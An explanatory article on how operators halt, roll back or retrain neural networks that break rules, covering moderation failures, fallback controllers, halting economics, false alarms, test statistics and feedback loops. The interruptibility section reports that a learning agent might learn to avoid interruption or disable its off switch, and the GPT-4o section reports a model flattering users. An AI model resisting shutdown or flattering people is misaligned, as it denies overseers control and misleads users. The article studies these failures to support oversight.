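# Halting or retraining a neural network after it breaks a rule

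## What can be done when a network breaks a rule

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. An operator who finds the network breaking a rule therefore has no faulty line of code to correct. The operator can stop the network, wholly or in part, or change its weights, and most real responses combine the two.

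A *condition* is a stated, checkable limit on what a network may output or do, and a *violation* is an output or action that breaks it. The *monitor* is the program or person that checks outputs against the condition while the network runs. A *false alarm* is a monitor's report of a violation that did not happen.

### A prohibited message gets through

Suppose a messaging service runs every post through a content classifier, a network that outputs the probability that a text is prohibited. The service holds back any post that scores above 0.5 and publishes the rest. The rule is that the service must not publish threats against an ethnic or national group. Somebody posts such a threat with the key word misspelled, the classifier outputs 0.18, and the service publishes the post. That post is the *triggering input*, the input on which the violation occurred.

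The monitor here has to be something other than the classifier, such as a user who reports the post, a reviewer who audits a sample, or a second program. Often there is none. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 1,000 posts that the social network's moderators had labelled and 1,000 random ones. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but in the random sample they judged 4.5 times as many posts harmful as the service had flagged, so the service had caught about 22% of the harmful posts. That figure depends on the researchers' own judgement, and it doesn't measure a network alone because Bluesky mixes automation with human review. It does suggest how many violations go unnoticed, so that no one chooses a response.

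Suppose a user does report the threat. A simplified classifier with two features can illustrate what retraining would do. The feature x₁ is 1 if the post names a group, and x₂ is 1 if it contains the misspelled threat. The classifier computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Say w₁ = 0.5, b = −2, and w₂ = 0 because the misspelling never appeared in training. The threat has both features, so z = −1.5 and p = 0.18.

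The *loss* measures how wrong an output was. For a post that should be classified as prohibited, the loss is −ln p, which is 1.70 here and would be zero for a perfect output. A *gradient step* moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In this classifier, the step adds η(y − p)x to each weight and η(y − p) to b, where y is the correct label (1 for prohibited, 0 for acceptable) and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, chosen large to make the effect easy to see, w₁ rises to 1.32, w₂ to 0.82 and b to −1.18. The same post now scores 0.72, so the service would hold it back.

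One training step corrected the network's score for the triggering input. It also raised the score of a post that names the group but contains no threat from 0.18 to 0.53, which is above the threshold. This happened because the step raised every weight that was active on the triggering input, whether or not it was related to the threat. The same thing happens in a network with billions of weights, where nobody can work out the side effects by hand.

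### The responses in order of reach

| Response | What it changes | How fast it acts | Whether the operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the output | One output | At once, if the monitor checks before release | Yes, by releasing the output |
| End the session | One user's exchange with the network | At once | Partly: the user can start again but may lose the earlier exchange |
| Switch to a fallback | Which system produces the outputs | At once, if the fallback is already running | Yes, by switching back |
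| Roll back to a checkpoint | All the weights, to an earlier saved set | Minutes to about a day | Yes, if the operator kept the newer weights |
| Withdraw the model | Whether anyone can use the network | Quickly, if users reach it only through the operator's servers | Yes, unless the operator deletes it |
| Edit a few weights | A chosen handful of weights | Often minutes or hours, plus testing | Yes, from a checkpoint |
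| Fine-tune on the triggering input | Potentially every weight, usually slightly | Often minutes or hours, plus testing | Yes, from a checkpoint |
| Retrain on a corrected dataset | The data and all the weights | Hours for a small classifier, months for the largest models, plus testing | Yes, from a checkpoint |

No row undoes what the network has already done. If two hundred people have read the threat, deleting it does not change that.

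A *halt* means stopping an output, a session, a training run or a whole model. A *fallback* is a simpler, trusted system that takes over during a halt. Control engineers have long used this idea under the name Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the design as having three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. For the messaging service, the fallback might be a list of banned words and a queue for human reviewers. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a network's weights, and a *rollback* is a return to an earlier checkpoint. *Retraining* means changing the weights by further training, on anything from one example to the full dataset. Fine-tuning is retraining on a small scale.

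Real operators have more precise options than these eight. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, adds caps on the number of prompts, bans on particular users, lists of customers who keep access when others lose it, and limits on the outside tools a model may use. It lets either a person or a program trigger a restriction. Automatic triggers suit fast-moving failures, but a person has to act when the monitoring has missed the problem or the decision needs thought.

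*Deployment Corrections* gives two examples of full withdrawal. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. Few other products depended on either. According to the paper, companies are unlikely to withdraw a model as readily once many products depend on it. The theory of when to halt a network covers this kind of disruption.

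### What a halt leaves in place

Facebook faced a much worse version of the messaging service's problem in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook Live. Its classifiers did not flag the video. According to the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), no user reported the broadcast while it was live, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time people had viewed it about 4,000 times.

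Facebook then computed a digital fingerprint of the New Zealand shooter's video so that its systems could block matching copies at upload, according to ITPro's *Facebook offers insight into how the NZ shooter video spread*. The systems blocked more than 1.2 million copies in the first 24 hours. About 300,000 more got through because people had re-cut the video, filmed it off a television or recorded their screens, and Facebook removed those later. It eventually found over 800 visually distinct variants and added audio matching to catch copies whose picture had changed too much.

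Fingerprinting blocks copies of a known video but does not change the weights of the classifier that missed the original, so a new attack filmed in the same way could also go undetected. Rosen explained why retraining could not fix this quickly. A classifier needs many thousands of examples, attacks of this kind are rare, and a network that learned to flag similar footage might also flag thousands of video-game streams and overwhelm the reviewers. Eight months later, according to MIT Technology Review's *This is how Facebook's AI looks for bad stuff* (2019), a Facebook engineering manager still described the amount of training data as very small and welcomed footage from the Metropolitan Police.

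A rollback goes further than a block because it takes the failing weights out of service, but it leaves in place whatever produced them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The release finished on a Friday. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that when the older version was back in place, the company was still testing fixes and revising how it used feedback from users. Training the model the same way again could have brought the flattery back.

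### Covering the gap while the network retrains

Retraining, by contrast, is slow. Until somebody has collected and labelled examples, trained the network and tested the result, the old weights keep producing the same outputs, and every threat with the same misspelling gets through. Operators therefore often halt the network first and retrain it afterwards. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described both steps in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). He said a system should switch to a more reliable backup when a mistake is likely, while an outer loop of people and programs gathers data on the unfamiliar case, retrains the system and revalidates it.

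*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains a failed network while a safe controller is in charge. In the older Simplex design, the safe controller stayed in charge permanently once it took over, and nothing corrected the controller that had failed. One test system was a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. As an example of a safe controller, the paper describes one that brakes as hard as it can, which takes a distance of v²/(2a) at speed v and maximum deceleration a. The monitor has to switch to this controller while that distance is still shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

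While the safe controller is running, the network keeps computing the actions it would have taken. A training program simulates each action one moment ahead, assigns a large penalty to any that would have taken the system out of the safe region, and updates the network's weights. The network regains control only after passing another check. For a simulated pendulum and a simulated artificial pancreas, this check simulated the retrained network some way into the future to confirm that the monitor would not have to step in again.

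Actions that break a rule can be useful training data. In pendulum tests, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the safe controller's replacement for each bad action and others on the bad action with a penalty attached. Over 1,000 test starts, the networks trained only on replacements produced an unrecoverable action every time, and those trained on penalised mistakes never did. However, these are small systems, and the safety guarantee depends on knowing their physics. There is no equation for which social media posts a list of banned words will handle correctly. If the fallback is human review, it may also be slow. On Bluesky, the median delay was 7.1 seconds for a pornography label and 8.4 days for "rude", a label that relies more on human judgement.

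### Retraining with and without a person's approval

In the arrangements at Facebook and OpenAI, people decided when to change a model and whether to release the result. With automatic retraining, people no longer make these decisions. When a monitor reports a violation or a fall in accuracy, a person or another program labels the input that triggered the report. The training program adds the labeled input to the dataset and updates the weights. The system then redeploys the network, and the monitor checks the new outputs.

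Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, describes such a pipeline for ordinary prediction models. The pipeline can start on a schedule, when new data arrive, when the model's performance drops or when the pattern of the data shifts. It checks the incoming data before training. It stops if the format is unexpected, so that a team can investigate, and retrains the model if only the statistics of the data have changed. After training, it compares the new model with the current one, both overall and on separate segments of the data, because a better average can hide a worse result for one region or group. The new model then handles a small share of live traffic as a test, called a canary release. The pipeline also records where the previous model is, in case the team needs to roll back.

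*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports that engineers maintained models by hand, in teams, over many rounds, although the interviewers had expected the work to be largely automated. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a partly automated process for OpenAI's own content classifier. A program picks messages out of live traffic, people label them, the team retrains the classifier, and staff try to break each new version before its release.

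Even the canary release can make the overall result worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared policies on 13 data streams in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. They had expected the policy that could retrain, alert a person or roll back to do best throughout, but it did not. When one retrain was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and the rollback with it, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams.

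### Where the loop goes wrong

The first danger is a *wrong label*. If a hurried reviewer marks the misspelled threat as acceptable, the gradient step from the worked example moves the network in the wrong direction and lowers the post's score from 0.18 to 0.11. Markov and colleagues expect such mistakes and look for them. They split the training data in two, train a model on each half, and have each model score the half it has not seen. People then check a sample of the cases where the model and the label disagree. If more than 30% of the sampled labels are wrong, they relabel all the disputed cases. Faulty data can do the same damage even when reviewers make no mistakes. Sadeghian and colleagues note that a broken data feed can look just like a real change in the world, and a network that retrains on it learns the fault.

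Even with correct labels, a fix can be too narrow, so that the network catches one misspelling but misses the next. It can also be so broad that the network starts to refuse or alter acceptable outputs, like the harmless post that ended up at 0.53. This is called *over-correction*, and it happened with real messages in OpenAI's classifier. An early version rated the bare words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. It also reacted to the phrase "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful.

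To reduce the bias, the team added 69,000 artificial examples that paired the same insults with names of groups and with names of objects. Their measure of accuracy for hateful content, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551, but some of the bias remained. The equivalent for the two-feature classifier is to train on the harmless post as well, labeled "acceptable", which brings w₁ back down and leaves w₂ unchanged.

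The remaining danger is that updates compound, because each one starts from the network the last one produced, and the current network's scores help to choose what people label next. Markov and colleagues have people label messages that score high, messages that score near 0.5, and a random sample. Only 3.4% of the random sample broke any rule, compared with about 40% of the whole selection. But without the random sample, a prohibited message that the classifier scored at 0.05 would never be labelled, and the classifier could keep missing such messages from one version to the next.

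Changes can also add up within a single release. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT‑4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but people at OpenAI approved the release because the automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

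## Theory: when to halt and when to retrain

A halt prevents further violations, but it also deprives users of the network's service. An operator can compare the harm prevented with the value lost by measuring both in the same unit, such as dollars per hour. Suppose a network produces N outputs an hour, a fraction p of them are violations, and each violation does harm worth c. The expected harm is N × p × c per hour. Let V be what the operator and the users would lose if the fallback ran for an hour instead of the network. The operator should halt the network when N × p × c is greater than V.

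Suppose the messaging service's classifier misses one threat an hour, and each published threat does $200 of harm. Switching to the fallback of banned words and human reviewers would cost $500 an hour in wages and delayed posts. Expected harm is only $200 an hour, so the classifier should stay on. If a new misspelling spreads and the classifier misses five threats an hour, expected harm rises to $1,000 an hour and the service should switch to the fallback. The break-even point is 2.5 missed threats an hour.

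The network can return to service when its expected harm after the fix, from both the remaining old failures and any new ones the fix caused, is less than V. Suppose retraining cuts missed threats from five an hour to one, but the new classifier wrongly holds back 400 harmless posts an hour. If a missed threat costs $200 and a wrongly held post costs $1, the total is $600 an hour. That is more than V, so the classifier should stay off, even though it now catches 80% of the threats it used to miss. If another round of training reduces the wrongly held posts to 100 an hour, the total falls to $300, which is less than V, and the classifier can return.

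A halt can also have a one-off cost, especially when other companies have built products on the network. If switching to the fallback breaks those products and costs $3,000, a halt that saves $500 an hour (the $1,000 of harm minus V) takes six hours to recover that cost. The operator should then halt if the fix will take longer. If a rollback can fix the failure within an hour, leaving the network on may be cheaper.

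### Numbers the operator rarely has

An operator usually knows N and can estimate V. The harm per violation, c, is much harder to estimate. Most threats lead to nothing and a few precede an attack, so the average harm depends on rare cases that the service may never have seen. If c is $20,000 rather than $200, the break-even rate drops from 2.5 in 10,000 posts to 2.5 in a million.

The violation rate is also uncertain when the first report comes in. One violation in an hour is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average from 0.03 to 5.6 an hour, which includes values on both sides of the break-even point. That range assumes that somebody reports every violation. If the service caught only 22% of them, as the researchers estimated for Bluesky, one report would represent four or five violations. The operator also cannot know the rate of new failures until somebody has tested the fix.

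Uncertainty can favour a halt even when the network is probably safe enough to leave on. Suppose the operator estimates a 70% chance that the classifier misses one threat an hour and a 30% chance that it misses ten. The expected harm is 0.7 × $200 + 0.3 × $2,000 = $740 an hour, which is more than the $500 the halt costs. The operator can also end a halt as soon as better measurements arrive, but cannot undo the harm from a published threat. The case for halting is weaker when the fallback is dangerous too, because V then includes the fallback's harm.

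### Most alarms can be false

So far the calculation has treated every report of a violation as true. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is a violation, and the monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly reports 0.1% of acceptable outputs. A million outputs then contain 100 violations, of which the monitor catches 95. They also contain 999,900 acceptable outputs, and the monitor reports about 1,000 of those. Only 95 of the 1,095 alarms are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

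P(violation | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.087

People who hear that a monitor is 95% or 99% accurate tend to expect most of its alarms to be real. This is the base-rate fallacy, which ignores how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real intrusions, only 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them at that rate.

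Retraining on every alarm would therefore train the network mostly on false alarms. For every 95 real violations, the network would be trained to treat about 1,000 acceptable outputs as prohibited. These errors may not cancel out, because a monitor often repeats the same kind of mistake. If the monitor keeps flagging harmless posts that name an ethnic group, the network over-corrects.

Catching more violations barely helps, because even if a monitor caught all 100, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would make about 90% of them real. A person who checks each alarm can have the same effect, if there are few enough to read. The messaging service would get about 11 alarms an hour, which one reviewer could handle, but a network with ten million outputs an hour would get about 11,000.

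How far to trust an unchecked alarm depends on the response. There are 10.5 false alarms for each real one, so blocking a single output makes sense if the harm from a violation is more than about 10.5 times the cost of blocking an acceptable output. The messaging service should block, because a violation does $200 of harm and blocking an acceptable output costs $1. It should not shut down the whole classifier at every alarm, because with 11 alarms an hour the classifier would hardly ever run. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Retraining on an unchecked alarm is harder to justify than blocking one output, because the update affects every later output.

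### How much testing a fix needs

Suppose the operator wants to show that a retrained network violates the condition less than once in 10,000 outputs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. So 30,000 trials without a violation give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

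In general, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had seen no complications from an operation and might conclude that it never caused any. The upper limit falls to the messaging service's break-even rate of 2.5 missed threats in 10,000 posts after 12,000 trials without a failure.

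Each trial has to resemble real use, and a reviewer has to judge the output correctly. At 30 seconds a post, reviewing 30,000 posts takes 250 hours. The trials must also be independent, because 30,000 posts in which users copy the same few messages provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent posts.

A network that passes 30,000 trials without a violation still has an even chance of at least one violation in its next 30,000 outputs, if every possible violation rate was equally likely before the test. The messaging service's classifier would produce that many outputs in three hours. Under the same assumption, the expected harm is still low, at about $67 an hour, so the service could restart the classifier if it made no other kind of error.

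The required number of tests goes up if a violation occurs during testing. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To be 99% confident that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies, engineers needed to run 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed, they had to repair the fault and test again.

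One proposal was to make the repaired software retake the same test from the beginning. Under that rule, even software that nobody had repaired would eventually pass if it could retake the test often enough. Littlewood and Wright instead counted all the trials together, including those before the repair, and required 6,635 in total once there had been one failure. If the software failed on the first trial, it needed 6,634 more trials without a failure after the repair. If it failed on trial 1,000, it needed 5,635 more, and if it failed on the last trial of the original test, it needed 2,033 more.

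Their calculation doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a new fault. This matters more for a neural network than for ordinary software, because retraining can change every weight, and the old weights' successes may be weak evidence of how the new ones will perform. A cautious operator could ignore those successes but still count the failure, which would require 6,634 further trials in the reactor case. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues proposed a conservative way to use an old system's failure history to assess a replacement that people believe to be better, but the operator of a retrained network still needs to test whether it is better.

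### Using a failure for training or for testing

Once the network has trained on the triggering input, that input is a poor test of the fix. After its one training step, the two-feature classifier would pass a test on the misspelled threat even if it still missed every other misspelling, because the step fitted the weights to this one. The 3/n formula applies only to inputs that were not used in choosing the weights.

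The operator should still rerun the triggering input, because the fix did not work if the retrained network fails on it. The operator learns very little from a pass about how the network will behave on other inputs.

The operator can test whether the fix generalises by keeping some failures out of training, but this leaves the classifier fewer examples to learn from. Say the messaging service collects 100 threats with new misspellings, trains on 50 and tests on the other 50. If the classifier catches all 50 test posts, the service can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of such threats. When failures are as rare as the attack videos that Facebook needed, an operator may not be able to spare any for testing.

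Withheld examples also lose their value if the operator uses them repeatedly, because the operator is then selecting weights by their test results, even if no test post enters the training data. A classifier that misses 10% of such threats has a 0.5% chance of catching all 50 in the test. But if a pipeline keeps training new versions until one passes, and each version has the same independent chance, 100 attempts give about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck.

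Axelsson had a related doubt about an evaluation in which intrusion detectors achieved low false-alarm rates. The detectors' developers had worked with training data very similar to the final test data, so the results did not show how the detectors would handle unfamiliar traffic.

### Timing retraining by its cost

Most research on when to retrain a model is about gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, rather than a broken rule. Retraining restores accuracy but takes resources. A common approach is to retrain whenever a statistical test, called a drift detector, finds that the data or the model's error rate has changed. These tests don't account for the resources that retraining takes.

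Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, developed an algorithm called CARA that does. They give the example of an estate agency whose clients ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, the agency's model is out of date, but retraining it would not help those clients. CARA therefore measures a *staleness cost*, which counts the model's errors on recent data and gives more weight to errors on cases similar to the ones users are asking about:

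staleness for one query q = average over recent data of [similarity(q, x) × error on x]

It adds this up over all the queries and subtracts the same quantity calculated on the model's original training data. If the data have not changed, the difference is zero, and a new model would be no better than the old one. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same units, as a number of wrong answers. One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and another at fixed intervals. CARA uses past data to set the parameters for all three.

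On data about forest cover in Colorado, the threshold version of CARA retrained about 17 times, and ADWIN, a standard drift detector, about 43 times. CARA's total cost was 26% above the lowest possible, compared with 74% for ADWIN, but CARA answered only 66% of queries correctly, compared with 80% for ADWIN. These figures are averages over a range of retraining costs. CARA made more errors, as its designers intended, because it accepts errors when correcting them would cost too much.

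Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, wrote the total cost of a retraining schedule as

C = α × (number of retrains) + sum of the model's error rates over all periods

where α is the cost of one retrain. At α = 1, a retrain costs as much as getting every prediction wrong for one period. The error rates of future models are unknown, so the method forecasts them with a simple regression on the performance of past models. It then compares two forecasts of total cost, one for retraining now and one for keeping the current model. To be cautious, it uses a high estimate of each, the 95th percentile, and retrains if the estimate for retraining is lower.

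The paper also derives a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Over T periods, the best schedule contains at most T − √(α/L) retrains, where L is the most that one more period's data can change the error rate. With T = 10, α = 1 and L = 0.01, the limit is zero, so the operator can rule out retraining without forecasting anything.

The method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets tested, and CARA narrowly beat it on the flight delay dataset. On Australian electricity prices, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1) and 0.1 times when it was high (α = 0.9). ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because it cannot take the retraining cost into account.

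These methods trade off accuracy against cost and do not optimise for safety. If a violation occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a fix that removes every violation improves accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. With α = 0.1, that gain would take 1,000 periods to offset the cost of a single retrain, so the method would not retrain the network. An operator could weight a published threat much more heavily than an ordinary error, but would then need enough past violations to forecast future ones.

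*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary by Cash App, the payments company where some of the researchers work, describes future performance as the only unknown in the formula. In a decision about safety, the harm per violation is usually unknown too. Both methods also cover only the choice between keeping the current model and retraining it, not the option of halting it. Regol and colleagues note that deploying a new model generally carries a higher risk, but the formula can include that risk only as part of α. The formula also leaves out the instability that can build up when a network repeatedly trains on data shaped by its own outputs.

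### When a halt becomes part of the lesson

A halt can affect what a network learns. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward over time. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing for the trip. If the robot learns from these trips, going outside appears to be worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

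The operator wanted to protect the robot from the rain but accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job. If the robot could reach its off switch, it might learn to disable the switch for the same reason. Conversely, if the operator always put the robot down next to an easy, high-reward task after a halt, the robot could learn to get itself halted.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often an operator has done so before. In their design, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen action with one the designers specified, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff. Whether interruptions bias the agent depends on how it learns.

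Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the long-term value, Q, of each action in each situation. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation, they move the estimate for that action towards these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the new situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes next)

The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When an operator forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action's value in its estimate, while Q-learning does so only if the action is the best one.

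In the paper's example, γ = 0.5 and an agent can repeat either of two tasks. The worse task gives a reward of 0.9 each time, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8 in the long run. The better task gives 1 each time and is worth 2, but it takes the agent to a place where an operator may force it to take an action with no reward. That forced action is worth at most 1, because the agent loses one reward and can then carry on as before. When the operator intervenes, Sarsa's target for the better task is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, while Q-learning's is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the operator intervenes half the time, Sarsa's average target is at most 1.75. That is less than 1.8, so the Sarsa agent settles on the worse task and never goes where the operator can interrupt it.

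A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When the operator forces an action, the algorithm updates its estimate with the action the agent would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data instead can also introduce a bias. For instance, if operators interrupt mainly when things are going badly, the remaining data make the agent's behaviour look better than it was.

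The proofs for both algorithms hold only in the long run and in a finite environment where the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent also has to keep trying every action, so an interruption cannot be certain to take effect at first. The probability that it takes effect rises towards 1 as the agent learns, which is a drawback for an emergency stop. The paper leaves open whether the same can be done for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. These methods include the policy-gradient algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models.

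Safe interruptibility also assumes that the rewards are correct and that the agent should learn nothing from being stopped, so the warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain and the operator would have to fetch it every time. If the behaviour that led to the halt was the problem, the operator has to correct it separately, by changing the rewards or retraining the agent on examples of what it did wrong.

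## Theory: when repeated self-updating is stable

A *self-updating system* is a deployed system whose weights change from live data without a human approving each change. Its outputs can affect the data it trains on next, which creates a *feedback loop*. For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the next model trains on a default that the last one helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and shows when repeated retraining stabilizes.

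### Retraining on data the model has changed

Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that result when the operator deploys a model with those weights. Each retraining finds the weights with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss over data from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same weights again. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

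- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If the weights move by a distance r, the data move by at most εr. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. If the weights or a data point move by r, the slope changes by at most βr.
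- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum curvature. The loss, as a function of the weights, is a bowl that curves upwards at least as sharply as (γ/2)θ², so it has exactly one lowest point.

Suppose two sets of weights differ by r. The data then differ by at most εr, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεr. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεr/γ. One round of retraining so multiplies the distance between any two sets of weights by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks every round and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start.

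A one-number model makes this concrete. Suppose the messaging service predicts how many threats it will find in the next hour and assigns reviewers in proportion. Users report one threat an hour, and the reviewers find s more for every threat predicted. If the service uses each hour's count as its next prediction, then

next estimate = 1 + s × current estimate

With s = 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, the next estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. With s = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, reaching about 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty. In reality the growth would stop when the reviewers ran out of posts to flag, but the equation doesn't include that limit.

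Here s is the sensitivity. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition for convergence is s < 1. Perdomo and colleagues used this recurrence to show that retraining can diverge when ε exceeds γ/β. At s = 1.2 there is a stable point at −5, but retraining moves every other estimate further from it.

A stable model can still be bad. At s = 0.5 the service predicts two threats an hour and finds two, but it found one of them only because of the prediction. The bank's model can likewise look accurate because its predictions help cause the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces itself. In their example, a coin's bias depends partly on the model's prediction, and the optimal model exaggerates the bias because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Neither stability nor optimality requires a model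 to meet a safety condition, so a loop can settle on a model that breaks the condition in every round.

### What fails for deep networks

Strong convexity fails even for a tiny two-layer network. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output equals the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the network always outputs zero. A strongly convex loss cannot have two lowest points with a higher point between them. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with very different weights.

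Smoothness fails in the same network because the slope of the loss with respect to w₁ depends on w₂, and its rate of change has no upper limit as w₂ grows. Sensitivity is a problem wherever a system acts on a threshold. A tiny weight change can move a post's score from 0.49 to 0.51, and the service then holds back a post it would have published. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

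If any of the three assumptions fails, repeated retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to get better scores. When the bank updated its model one gradient step at a time, the model converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities they tried met their condition for that method. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for a loss that is not convex in the weights, but it needs a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. An operator would have to check that assumption for their own system, and data on how users respond to a model are hard to get without deploying it.

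Data that the model cannot influence make the loop more stable. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a fraction α of the data does not depend on the model, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Suppose the service mixes its counts with data from a region where it never sends extra reviewers and users report one threat an hour. If that region supplies 25% of the data, the recurrence with s = 1.2 becomes

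next estimate = 1 + 0.9 × current estimate

This settles at 10, although the rate without any influence from the model is 1. Having a quarter of the data be independent is enough to stop the runaway growth here, but far too little to make the estimate accurate.

### Training on failures alone

A system that retrains itself on its violations also changes its own training data, because the operator or program selects the failures. Suppose violations are 1% of live traffic but 50% of the retraining batch. A *calibrated* classifier is one whose scores match real frequencies, so that 1% of the outputs it scores at 0.01 are violations. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input x is a violation are

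odds = [P(x | violation) / P(x | acceptable)] × [share of violations / share of acceptable cases]

The last factor is 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, in live traffic and 0.5/0.5, or 1, in the batch. Retraining on the batch therefore multiplies the odds for every input by 99. If an input has a real risk of 1%, its odds rise from 1/99 to 1, so a classifier that is perfectly calibrated to the batch scores it at 50%. An input with a real risk of 0.1% gets 9%, and one with a risk of 10% gets 92%.

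The calculation assumes that the batch and the traffic differ only in their class proportions, so violations look the same in both, and so do acceptable cases. If that assumption holds, reweighting corrects the error. The training program multiplies the loss on each violation by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the loss on each acceptable case by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which gives the weighted batch the same proportions as the traffic. The operator can also correct a finished classifier by subtracting ln 99, about 4.6, from z, the number the classifier converts into a probability.

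Triggering inputs usually break this assumption because they are the violations that the network missed. If most of them contain a new misspelling, the batch makes that misspelling look far more typical of threats than it is, and correcting the class proportions does not fix this. The operator needs a random sample of traffic to find out how common each kind of violation is. Selecting examples by score, as OpenAI did for its content classifier, does not change how often a given text is a violation, provided that people label every selected message and the team keeps the acceptable ones too. In theory, the scores therefore stay calibrated.

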